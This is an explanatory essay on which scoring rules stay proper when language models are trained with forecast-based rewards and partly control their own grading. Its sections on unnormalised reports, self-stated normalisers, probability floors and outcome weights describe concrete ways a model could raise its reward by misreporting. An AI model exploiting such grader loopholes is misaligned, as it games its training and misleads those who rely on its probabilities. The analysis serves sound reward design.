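# Which scoring rules stay incentive compatible when AI systems grade their own probabilistic predictions

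## What a proper scoring rule guarantees and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the event. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, the formula combines that forecast with whether it rained to produce a single number. Meteorologists devised the first of these rules around 1950, economists and psychologists later used them to elicit people's beliefs, and AI developers now use them as rewards when they train language models to state probabilities. Statisticians call a rule proper if a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probabilities it actually believes.

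Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. For each question, the model read news from before a cutoff date, reasoned about the question and gave one probability. One question, with a cutoff of January 15, 2026, was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1. A separate resolver, which never saw the forecast, determined the answer from later articles. The model's reward was the forecast's score against that answer.

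In this arrangement, the model controls only the number it writes. The researchers chose the question, the formula and its scale, and events determined the answer. In other training arrangements, the model may also choose the answer its confidence refers to, or even produce the label used to score it. The classical guarantee applies to the tariff question. Whether it also applies when the model controls more depends on conditions that are easy to miss in the usual one-line statement of the guarantee.

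### Three rules and one worked case

A forecaster submits a normalised report q, which assigns each possible outcome a non-negative number, with the numbers summing to one. The probabilities it believes are p. If outcome i occurs, the forecaster scores S(q, i), so its expected score is Σᵢ pᵢ S(q, i). The rule is proper if, for every possible p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if, for every possible p, all other reports have a lower expected score than q = p.

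Only a strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest report the forecaster's single best option. Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design* that a rule paying the same constant whatever happens is merely proper. A less trivial example is the zero-one score, which pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes one of two outcomes is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 whether they report 51%, 70% or 99%.

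Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, list three standard rules that are strictly proper for any number of outcomes:

- Logarithmic: S(q, i) = ln qᵢ.
- Brier, or quadratic: S(q, i) = 2qᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ² − 1. This is minus the squared distance between the report and the list that has a 1 at outcome i and 0 everywhere else.
- Spherical: S(q, i) = qᵢ / √(Σⱼ qⱼ²).

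A higher score is better under all three rules. Much of the literature flips the sign and treats scores as penalties, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most recent work does this. Many papers on yes-or-no questions, including Turtel and colleagues', also define the Brier score as −(q − y)², where q is the probability of yes and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. This is exactly half of the formula above, which doesn't change which report is best.

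The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) notes that, with more than two outcomes, the logarithmic rule is essentially the only proper rule with this property. Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. For example, if the first of three outcomes occurs, reports of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both get a logarithmic score of −0.511, but their Brier scores are −0.26 and −0.24 and their spherical scores are 0.885 and 0.905.

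Now take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and who considers reporting 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0. These are the expected scores:

| Reported probability | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.420 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | −0.500 | 0.729 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | −0.600 | 0.700 |

The Brier entry for 0.9, for example, comes from a score of −0.02 if the event happens and −1.62 if it does not: 0.7 × (−0.02) + 0.3 × (−1.62) = −0.50. All three columns fall as the report moves away from 0.7. The scales are arbitrary, so comparing a gap of 0.08 in one column with a gap of 0.033 in another means little, but ratios of gaps within a column are meaningful. Reporting 1.0 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 2.25 times as much as reporting 0.9 does under Brier, about 1.9 times as much under the spherical rule, and infinitely more under the logarithmic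 rule. Trainers usually cap this infinite loss. Turtel and colleagues clip every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the worst logarithmic score to about −6.9 and makes the bottom-left entry roughly −2.07.

An intuitive scoring rule can fail to be proper. One example is what Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If the forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7, its average score is 0.58 for reporting 0.7, 0.66 for 0.9 and 0.70 for 1.0, so it gains by exaggerating. The spherical rule divides the linear score by the length of the report, √(Σⱼ qⱼ²), which reverses the order of these three reports and puts the honest one first.

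Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason for "playing the system" by exaggerating in this way. The original score is a penalty that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting the observed frequency of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44.

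Later authors disagree about how much Brier established. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the paper with showing that the quadratic rule rewards honest probabilities, while Border finds its argument hard to follow. The paper's explicit mathematical statement is only that a forecaster who must give the same forecast on every occasion does best by giving the actual frequency. The algebra is identical, though, if beliefs replace frequencies.

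### The convex curve behind every proper rule

The honest expected score, G(p), is the score a forecaster expects when they believe p and report p. The top row of the table shows G(0.7).

G is convex, meaning that a chord between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a fixed report q, the expected score Σᵢ pᵢ S(q, i) is a linear function of the belief p, which is a straight line when there are two outcomes. Each possible report gives one such function. Under a proper rule no report beats the honest one, so G(p) is the largest value any of these functions takes at p, and the maximum of a family of linear functions is always convex.

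The converse is what makes G useful. Any bounded convex function on the set of normalised reports generates a proper rule, through the formula

S(q, i) = G(q) + G′ᵢ(q) − Σⱼ qⱼ G′ⱼ(q),

where G′(q) is the list of slopes of G at q (any valid choice of supporting slopes, if G has a kink there). Strictly convex functions give strictly proper rules. And apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores, every proper rule has this form, so choosing a proper rule and choosing a convex curve come to the same thing.

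With two outcomes, the formula can be shown by plotting G against the probability of yes. A forecaster who reports r chooses the tangent to the curve at r. The tangent's height at 1 is the score if the event happens, its height at 0 is the score if it does not, and its height at the forecaster's true belief p is the expected score. For the Brier rule at r = 0.9, the curve has height −0.18 and slope 1.6, so the tangent's height is −0.02 at 1, −1.62 at 0 and −0.50 at 0.7, as in the worked case. Because the curve is convex, the tangent never rises above it, and if the curve has no straight segments, the two touch only at r. Any report other than p then gives a lower expected score than reporting p.

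John McCarthy published the theorem in 1956 without a proof, by Border's account, and Hendrickson and Buehler supplied a full one in 1971. That same year, Leonard Savage published the version for finitely many outcomes that now often carries his name. Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous and extended it to general outcome spaces. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the original problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his actual subjective probabilities. Someone named Gleason had found an error affecting the case of two possible weathers, but by then McCarthy "had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue".

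The three standard rules correspond to three bowls. For two outcomes:

- The logarithmic curve, Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, starts at 0, sinks to −0.693 at a belief of one half and climbs back to 0. Its sides become vertical at the two ends, which is where the infinite penalty for a wrong certainty comes from.
- The Brier curve, Σ pᵢ² − 1, is a parabola from 0 down to −0.5 and back. It bends equally everywhere, so a misreport costs twice the square of the error whether the true belief is 0.5 or 0.95.
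- The spherical curve, √(Σ pᵢ²), runs from 1 down to 0.707 and back. It bends most in the middle and straightens out towards the ends, so a small misreport costs less near certainty than near one half.

A designer can also choose the probabilities at which errors should count most and derive a scoring rule from that choice. Turtel and colleagues test two such rules from the beta family, one that puts the most weight on errors at low probabilities and another that puts it on errors around 0.5.

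Under all three rules, an honest forecaster expects a higher score when it is nearly certain than when it faces a coin flip. Under Brier, the expected scores are about 0 and −0.5. This difference does no harm when someone else picks the event, because the forecaster cannot make the tariff question easier, but it matters once the forecaster has some influence over what it forecasts.

### Scores as rewards, and the conditions on the guarantee

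A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could write, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise the average reward over its sampled replies. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this standard objective. Turtel and colleagues use a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which they sample eight replies to each question, score the forecast in each one and subtract the group's average score. Replies that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose a group has just two replies, stating 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their halved Brier rewards are −0.16 and −0.04, and the average is −0.10, so the 0.8 reply becomes more likely and the 0.6 reply less likely. If the event had not happened, the shift would have gone the other way. No single update favours honesty, because the report closer to the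 outcome always scores higher. Training favours honesty only across many questions that the model cannot tell apart. If 70% of them resolve to yes, the upward and downward pushes balance at a report of 0.7. Calling a reward "incentive compatible" for a model is a claim about where these pushes lead when the model reports honestly given everything it controls, and it does not require the model to want anything.

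So the guarantee does carry over to a reward, at least as a statement about the best attainable average. It rests on four conditions.

The reported probabilities must sum to one. Brier states this condition in his first equation, and Gneiting and Raftery define their rules only for probabilities that meet it. A yes-or-no forecast meets it automatically, since one probability determines the other. With more than two outcomes, someone has to enforce it, because a forecaster who could assign probability 1 to every outcome would get the maximum logarithmic score whatever happened.

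The rule and its weight have to be fixed beforehand. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying every score by the same positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report. Multiplying by a factor that varies with the outcome can change it. Meteorologists ran into this problem with skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. The reference does better on some outcomes than on others, so the division weights one outcome more heavily. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The effect can be large for a single forecast. Under a Brier skill score with a reference of 0.3, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting 0.3. The effect fades as independent forecasts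 accumulate, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 for the Brier case.

The outcome must come from outside the forecaster, and its probability must not depend on the report. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) presents scoring as a game against Nature in which the forecaster quotes a distribution and Nature then reveals the value. In the expected score Σᵢ pᵢ S(q, i), p stays fixed as the forecaster varies q, and every step of the tangent argument relies on this. If changing the report also changed p, the forecaster could move along the curve as well as choose a tangent to it, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Turtel and colleagues' resolver satisfies the condition about as well as one could expect, since it works from articles published after the cutoff and has no access to the forecast.

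Finally, the forecaster must care only about its expected score, which Border states as an assumption about the expert. This means the forecaster must be risk neutral and have no other stake in the report. Risk attitudes are easier to correct for than other stakes, at least in theory. If the designer knows how the forecaster values money and that valuation is invertible, paying amounts whose value to the forecaster equals the proper score restores the incentive. Turtel and colleagues avoided one such other stake by leaving out a common training penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because it would have traded forecast quality against closeness to that model. People sometimes depart from the assumption in a benign direction, and McCarthy speculates in his letter that society may work better than incentive theory predicts because people want to do what others expect of them.

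In self-grading, the forecaster controls part of its own grading, and this takes four forms. A model may control the normaliser, so its reported probabilities need not sum to one. It may control how much a forecast counts toward the total score. It may choose the answer being graded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this third form, in which a model answers a question and then states its confidence in that answer, so it is forecasting its own success. Finally, a model may control the outcome label, either by writing the label or by influencing the event that the label records.

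## What theory says when reports need not sum to one

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event's three possible outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forecaster writes down three non-negative numbers, and the grader puts them straight into a scoring formula without checking that they sum to one. Questions with more than two options are common in current training sets. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, and 645 of those events had more than two options. The model writes its probabilities as text, so they need not sum to one.

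The table shows what the forecaster expects to score for reporting the truth, the truth doubled, or a 1 for every outcome.

| Rule | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (1, 0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −1.030 | −0.337 | 0 |
| Brier | −0.620 | −1.000 | −2.000 |
| Spherical | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.577 |
| Squared error on the realised outcome only | −0.400 | −0.120 | 0 |

If no entry may exceed 1, the logarithmic rule gives its highest score to the report (1, 1, 1). If entries may be larger, there is no best report, because multiplying every entry by ten always adds 2.30 to the score. The formula ln qᵢ does not penalize high entries, so the rule restrains a forecaster only when the entries must sum to one and raising one means lowering another.

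The Brier rule remains incentive compatible when reports need not sum to one. If the true probabilities are pᵢ and the reported ones are qᵢ, the expected score is 2Σpᵢqᵢ − Σqᵢ² − 1. This equals Σpᵢ² − 1 minus the squared distance between the report and the true probabilities, so reporting the true probabilities gives a higher expected score than any other list of numbers, whether or not that list sums to one.

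The spherical rule falls in between. *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the expected score as the length of the true probability list, here 0.616, times the cosine of the angle between that list and the report. Doubling a truthful report doesn't change the angle, so (1, 0.6, 0.4) ties with the truth, as does (5, 3, 2). The report (1, 1, 1) does worse because it points in a different direction. A grader who wants probabilities can divide the report by its sum.

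The last row shows how easily a programmer could lose the Brier rule's protection against misreporting. Yes-or-no questions can be graded with a single squared error, so a programmer might grade a longer list the same way, by −(1 − q_y)², where q_y is the number given to the outcome that occurred. With three outcomes, this rule gives its highest score to the report (1, 1, 1). It still rewards misreporting when the report must sum to one. The best report is then about (0.613, 0.355, 0.032), which has an expected score of −0.387 against −0.400 for the honest report, so a forecaster gains by reporting a probability near zero for the least likely outcome.

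### How the convex function extends beyond normalised reports

The honest expected score G explains all four rows. For a forecaster who believes p and reports q, averaging the general formula S(q, i) = G(q) + G′ᵢ(q) − Σⱼ qⱼG′ⱼ(q) over the outcomes gives

Σᵢ pᵢ S(q, i) = G(q) + Σᵢ G′ᵢ(q)(pᵢ − qᵢ).

The right-hand side is the height at p of the plane that touches G at q. When all reports must sum to one, only G's values on normalised lists matter. When a forecaster can report any non-negative numbers, q may be far from those lists, and whether the plane stays below G at p depends on G's shape away from them.

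If G is strictly convex over all positive lists, the plane lies below G everywhere except at q itself, so the honest report is again the unique best one. *Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Kanamori and Takenouchi, 2016) defines G for every positive list from the start. A forecaster's loss from misreporting is the vertical gap at p between G and the plane, which is called a Bregman divergence. For the Brier rule, this gap is the squared distance in the example above.

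The Brier rule stays incentive compatible when reports need not sum to one because its G, Σqᵢ² − 1, is strictly convex in every direction, and the general construction turns this G into exactly the usual Brier formula. Kanamori and Takenouchi list a family with the same property, the density-power scores, whose G is Σqᵢ^(1+γ)/γ for any positive γ. Brier is the case γ = 1, up to a constant.

The logarithmic rule's G, Σqᵢ ln qᵢ, is strictly convex over positive lists too, so the fault cannot lie there. Its slope in direction i is ln qᵢ + 1, and putting that into the general formula gives

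S(q, i) = ln qᵢ + 1 − Σⱼ qⱼ.

For a normalised report the last two terms cancel, so textbooks leave them out. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, give a general formula that yields the same total-mass term, which disappears when they write the log score in its familiar form for probability densities. The familiar logarithmic rule therefore omits terms that can be dropped only while the sum is fixed.

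Restoring the missing term repairs it. Dropping the constant 1, which affects nothing, the mass-penalised logarithmic rule is

S(q, y) = ln q_y − Σⱼ qⱼ.

The forecaster's expected score is Σpᵢ ln qᵢ − Σqᵢ. Raising qᵢ slightly increases the first sum at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ and the second at a rate of 1, so the two balance at qᵢ = pᵢ. This is the only maximum because the expression curves downward in every qᵢ. In the running example, the expected score is now −2.03 for the truthful report, −2.34 for the doubled report and −3 for the report of all ones.

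The weight on the penalty has to match the weight on the logarithm. If a designer halves the penalty to 0.5Σqⱼ, the best report becomes qᵢ = 2pᵢ, which here is (1, 0.6, 0.4). Rescaling the report to sum to one would still recover pᵢ, but a reader who took the raw numbers at face value would overestimate each probability by a factor of two.

Whether a scoring rule is safe without normalisation depends on its exact formula, not only on whether it is quadratic or logarithmic. Suppose someone rewrites the Brier score as 2qᵢ − Σqⱼ² − Σqⱼ, replacing the constant 1 with the sum of the report. Scores stay the same for reports that sum to one. But if other reports are allowed, the best report in the example is (0, 0, 0), which scores 0, while reporting the true probabilities has an expected score of −0.62. Since two formulas that agree on all normalised reports can have different best reports without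 normalisation, the formula as implemented needs checking.

### Homogeneous rules

The spherical rule belongs to a class that removes the problem in another way. A scoring rule is homogeneous if multiplying every number in the report by the same positive constant leaves the score unchanged. Kanamori and Takenouchi give the corresponding condition on G, which is that multiplying the list by a positive constant must multiply G by the same constant. Σⱼ qⱼG′ⱼ(q) then equals G(q), so two terms of the general formula cancel and the score is the slope G′ᵢ(q). For the spherical rule, G is the Euclidean length of the list, and G′ᵢ(q) is qᵢ divided by that length.

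Such a G cannot be strictly convex everywhere, because it is linear along any ray from the origin, such as the one through (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (5, 3, 2). So the plane that touches it at one point of a ray touches it along the whole ray, which explains the tie in the table. The rule elicits the correct proportions but leaves the total undetermined. It is therefore strictly proper among normalised reports but only proper among all positive ones, and anyone who uses the forecast must first rescale it to sum to one.

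Any proper rule has a homogeneous version, in which the grader divides the report by its sum before scoring it. The logarithmic rule then becomes ln(q_y/Σⱼqⱼ), and the report (1, 1, 1) counts as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and scores −1.099, which is below the expected score of −1.030 for a truthful report. This is the obvious fix for three outcomes, and it is roughly what Ye and colleagues do. Their grader sets negative entries to zero, normalises the list and scores it. A separate formatting check tests whether the raw sum was between 0.95 and 1.05. In their simpler setting, where the model carries no notes from one date to the next, failing that check alone deducts a third of a point. Under their Brier reward, (1, 1, 1) would therefore have an expected score of about −0.67 for the forecast and −1.0 in total. A list of zeros cannot be normalised, so the grader gives it the worst possible score.

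Statisticians developed homogeneous rules for cases where the grader can't compute the sum. Yu and colleagues work with energy-based models, neural networks that assign a positive weight to any image. Turning the weights into probabilities means dividing by their total over every possible image, usually written Z, which is out of reach. Under the logarithmic rule, −ln Z is part of the score and changes whenever the network changes, so the trainer cannot ignore it. Under a homogeneous rule it cancels. The family they use is the pseudo-spherical one,

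S(q, i) = qᵢ^γ / (Σⱼ qⱼ^(1+γ))^(γ/(1+γ)), for γ > 0,

which gives the spherical rule at γ = 1. Z disappears, but the denominator still adds something up over all outcomes, and Yu and colleagues estimate its effect on training from images sampled from the model.

For a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, even that sum is avoidable. The Hyvärinen score uses only the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the reported density at the value that occurred. With higher scores better, and for a single number x, it is

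S(q, x) = −(ln q)″(x) − ½[(ln q)′(x)]².

Multiplying q by a constant adds a constant to ln q, which differentiation removes. Suppose a forecaster reports a bell curve exp(−(x − m)²/2s²) without the factor that makes its area one. The score doesn't depend on the missing factor and equals 1/s² − (x − m)²/2s⁴. If the quantity follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expected score is 1/s² − (σ² + (μ − m)²)/2s⁴, which is largest when the forecaster reports the true centre and spread, m = μ and s² = σ².

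Parry and colleagues study local proper rules, which depend on the reported density only through its value and its first m derivatives at the outcome. Besides the logarithmic rule, which uses no derivatives, they find rules of exact order m for every even m and for no odd m, and all of these ignore the normalising constant. In Dawid and Musio's summary, every proper local rule of this kind is a linear combination of the logarithmic rule and a homogeneous one, so any dependence on normalisation comes from the logarithmic part.

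These results don't transfer directly to a multiple-choice question because there are no derivatives. Kanamori and Takenouchi study discrete substitutes, in which the score compares the reported weight of an outcome with the weights of its neighbours on a graph. These substitutes are useful when the outcomes are, say, all binary strings of length 100. For the three-outcome example, it is simpler for the grader to add up the three numbers.

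### Normalisers that the forecaster states

When a forecaster submits an unnormalised report, the grader computes the total. Letting the forecaster state the total itself is more dangerous. Suppose it submits weights (5, 3, 2), and the grader scores ln(weight/total) using the stated total without checking it. Stating the true total, 10, gives an expected score of −1.03, as before. Stating 5 raises it to −0.34, and stating 1 to 1.27. A smaller stated total always gives a higher expected score, so no stated total is optimal.

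The spherical score's homogeneity does not prevent manipulation if the forecaster supplies the denominator. For weights of 5, 3 and 2, the denominator should be √(5² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 6.16. A forecaster that reports 3.08 instead doubles its expected score from 0.616 to 1.233. Scale cancels only when the numerator and denominator are computed from the same list of weights. If the denominator is chosen separately, only the numerator depends on the list, and the score becomes a multiple of the linear score, which is improper.

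The incentives depend on which number the forecaster controls. If the grader uses a stated total only to convert the weights into a report, and computes every other sum itself, stating a false total is equivalent to submitting an unnormalised report. The Brier rule and the mass-penalised logarithmic rule then still have their optimum at the truth, and the spherical score still does not depend on the total. If the forecaster instead supplies the Brier rule's Σqⱼ² or the logarithmic rule's mass penalty, both rules fail in the same way as the spherical rule with a false length. The grader therefore has to compute any term that sums over all outcomes. The plain logarithmic rule has no such term apart from the total, so accepting a stated total always destroys its incentive compatibility.

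Statisticians met this problem when they tried to estimate Z as one more parameter of a model. Maximum likelihood, which is the logarithmic rule applied to data, cannot estimate Z this way. If c = −ln Z is a free parameter, every observation's score is ln(weight) + c, so raising c always improves the score. Noise-contrastive estimation (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) can estimate Z. In *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators*, Nagai and Yano (2026) recover this method as a special case of a broad class of proper rules by replacing −ln Z with a free parameter and averaging over random draws.

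The method mixes real observations with artificial ones. In the running example, the grader takes one actual outcome and one fake outcome drawn uniformly from the three possibilities. For each, it converts the forecaster's number qᵢ into a probability that the item is real, qᵢ/(qᵢ + ⅓), and scores that probability with the logarithmic rule. Inflating every qᵢ improves the score on the real item but worsens it on the fake one. The expected total is −1.352 for the true probabilities, −1.466 when they are doubled and −1.674 when every qᵢ is 1. Setting the slope with respect to qᵢ to zero gives qᵢ = pᵢ, so the forecaster can no longer rescale the true probabilities without lowering the expected score.

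This works because each item is either real or fake, so the two probabilities automatically sum to one. It also requires the grader to draw the fakes and know the distribution they came from. A forecaster may therefore state its own normaliser under a proper rule, provided the grader adds a test that exposes an understated one. Yu and colleagues note that, in practice, good results usually need a carefully designed noise distribution.

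### Scoring each outcome as a separate event

Another approach treats the three outcomes as separate yes-or-no events. The forecaster gives a probability for each event, a proper binary rule scores each probability, and the scores are added up. The halved Brier score for event j is −(qⱼ − yⱼ)², where yⱼ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and the sum over the three events is the full Brier score. This also explains why the full rule needs no normalisation. The squared error on the realised outcome and the bare logarithmic rule both fail because they ignore the probabilities given to events that did not happen. If the logarithmic rule also added ln(1 − qⱼ) for each of those events, the report (1, 1, 1) would score minus infinity, while the true probabilities would have an expected score of about −1.80.

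Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove something stronger about such sums. Call a set of reported probabilities coherent if some single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Their theorem has two halves:

- If a report is incoherent, there is a coherent report that scores strictly better however events turn out.
- If a report is coherent, no other report does at least as well in every case.

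Suppose a forecaster reports (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), which sums to 1.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each entry gives the coherent report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Under the Brier rule, the first report scores −0.41, −0.81 or −1.01, depending on which outcome occurs, and the second scores −0.38, −0.78 or −0.98. The coherent report scores 0.03 higher whichever outcome occurs, so it is the better report whatever the forecaster believes. Under the bare logarithmic rule, the first report always scores higher, because each of its entries is larger.

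The proof generalises that subtraction. Coherent reports form a convex region whose corners are the possible states of the world. Predd and colleagues use the scoring rule's Bregman divergence to project an incoherent report onto this region, and show that the projection is closer than the original report to every corner. A smaller divergence from a corner means a better score in that state.

Training therefore pushes more directly towards coherence than towards honesty, because correcting an incoherent report in this way raises the reward on every question, while honest probabilities earn more only on average over many questions. The push towards coherence may be weak, though. With three outcomes and the excess spread evenly among them, the Brier penalty is a third of the squared excess, so a report that sums to 1.05 loses less than 0.001.

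The theorem also covers events that overlap. In an example from Predd and colleagues, event E can happen only if F does, but a forecaster gives 0.95 to E and 0.55 to F. Checking whether the probabilities sum to one would not reveal this inconsistency. Reporting 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F instead gives a lower Brier penalty whether both events happen, only F does, or neither does.

The proof requires the binary score to be continuous, so a tiny change in the reported probability cannot make the score jump. The score may still be infinite when a forecast of 0 or 1 turns out wrong, so the binary logarithmic rule qualifies. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) removes the other main restriction, that the total must be a sum of separate scores, but still requires continuity on coherent reports. Richard Pettigrew had announced this result earlier with a flawed proof, and Michael Nielsen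 found a correct one at about the same time as Pruss.

The extension applies only to rules that are strictly proper by Pruss's definition, which requires the honest report to have a better expected score than every alternative, including incoherent ones. The bare logarithmic rule fails this requirement, and the spherical rule fails because some incoherent reports tie with the honest one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every rule that is strictly proper in the textbook sense penalizes incoherence, so one still has to check how each formula treats incoherent reports.

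Domination does not require full continuity, but something like it is necessary. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) gives the exact condition for rules with finite scores, which is roughly that the achievable scores leave no open gap along the boundary facing higher scores. A two-outcome rule built from two circular arcs has such a gap. At even odds, the forecaster's scores for the two outcomes are about 1.71 and 0.71, but they jump to about 0.71 and 1.71 as soon as the second outcome becomes slightly more likely. Suppose an incoherent report earns 1.2 on either outcome. Every coherent forecaster expects at least 1.207 from reporting honestly, so the rule remains strictly proper, yet no coherent report beats 1.2 on both outcomes. The standard rules have no such jumps, so the condition matters mainly for custom rewards with thresholds.

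### What a floor does to the logarithmic rule

One way to cap the logarithmic rule's infinite penalty is to set a minimum probability. In the logarithmic version of their reward, Ye and colleagues raise the realised outcome's probability to 0.001 whenever it is lower, before taking the logarithm. They prove that the resulting rule is no longer proper, even for reports that sum to one.

Their counterexample has two outcomes with true probabilities 1 − δ and δ, where δ is below 0.001. If the unlikely outcome occurs, the honest report and the report (1, 0) both receive the minimum score, ln 0.001. If the likely outcome occurs, (1, 0) scores 0 and the honest report scores slightly less, ln(1 − δ). Reporting (1, 0) therefore raises the expected score by −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ), which is about 0.0005 when δ is 0.0005.

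The floor reintroduces the normalisation problem, because the grader treats (1, 0) as (1, 0.001), which sums to more than one. The clipping in Turtel and colleagues' yes-or-no experiments avoids this by turning (1, 0) into (0.999, 0.001). An honest forecaster never loses under that version, but can no longer be distinguished from one who rounds extreme probabilities.

The incentive to misreport also applies to probabilities somewhat above the floor. With two outcomes, a forecaster gains by rounding true probabilities of up to about 0.0027 down to zero, because the floor still credits the outcome with 0.001, which offsets part of the loss. For an event with five or six options, the gain is at most a few thousandths of a point, probably too little to notice in training. The gain can be larger when there are many outcomes. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.8 and a hundred others have 0.002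 each. The honest report has an expected score of −1.42, but declaring the first outcome certain raises it to −1.38, even though that forecast rules out something with a 20% chance of happening. For their main experiments, Ye and colleagues use the Brier score, which is bounded and needs no floor.

### Whether language models' probabilities sum to one

How much this matters in practice depends partly on whether models' probabilities sum to one when nobody forces them to. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave the same 1,590 prompts to seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each prompt asked for a single probability in a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust it to fit its other answers. Potash checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite summed to one, and whether those of a set of exclusive hypotheses did. The models passed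 almost all of these checks.

The results were different on a harder test. One kind of item describes a news source's track record without saying whether the source is careful or careless. Potash asked the models how likely a reported claim was to be true, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful and if it was careless. By the law of total probability, the direct answer should equal the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by the probability of each kind of source. Across all items with a hidden factor like this, the average gap between the two was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial gaps that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

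Normalisation cannot remove these discrepancies. When Potash rescaled each model's hypothesis probabilities to sum to exactly one and repeated the comparison, the average discrepancy shrank by at most a quarter. Within every model, answers that differed more from their own decomposition also tended to be further from the correct probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of that relation is automatic, because two different estimates cannot both be right.

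In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) found larger gaps in two specialised classification systems, Jev and Laya. Both return a probability for every available label, and each list sums to one apart from rounding. Joy asked them to sort 2,500 texts into broad categories and, separately, into the specific labels within those categories. If the answers agreed, a category's probability would equal the total for its labels. Making them agree would have required moving between 22% and 35% of Jev's probability between categories, depending on the dataset, and between 42% and 69% of Laya's. These are not general-purpose language models, and changing the list of options may change how a system interprets the question, but the results show that probabilities can sum to one within each list and still disagree across lists.

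None of the systems in these two studies earned a reward for its answers during the test, so the results describe habits that models bring to a forecasting task. A logarithmic reward alone would push against the habit of summing to one. The results also suggest that enforcing the sum is easier than making answers to overlapping questions agree. To penalise disagreements like those Joy measured, a grader has to score the overlapping questions together, as in Predd and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the forecaster in the running example reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the three outcomes and, when asked separately, gives 0.7 to "outcome 2 or outcome 3". The three probabilities sum to one, so they pass any normalisation check, but they imply 0.5 for that combined event. With the Brier rule summed over all four events, reporting (0.42, 0.34, 0.24) and 0.58 instead would score 0.024 higher whatever happened.

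## What theory says about weights, question choice and timing

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster can still gain by misreporting if its score counts for more after some outcomes than after others, even if its reports always sum to one. If a grader doubles the score whenever the event happens, a forecaster that believes the event has a 0.7 chance does best by reporting about 0.82, whether the rule is logarithmic, Brier or spherical.

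### Weights that depend on the outcome

Let wᵢ be the weight on the score when outcome i occurs. The expected score is then Σᵢ pᵢwᵢS(q, i). Dividing by W = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ, which the report doesn't affect, gives Σᵢ (pᵢwᵢ/W) S(q, i). This is the ordinary expected score of someone who believes the probabilities pᵢwᵢ/W, so under a strictly proper rule the best report is those probabilities, which are proportional to weight times true probability. With a belief of 0.7 and weights of 2 and 1, the best report is 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.82. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, treat the same problem for continuous quantities such as inflation.

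Announcing the weights in advance does not help, because the derivation already assumes the forecaster knows them. The grader has to make the weights equal or change the formula.

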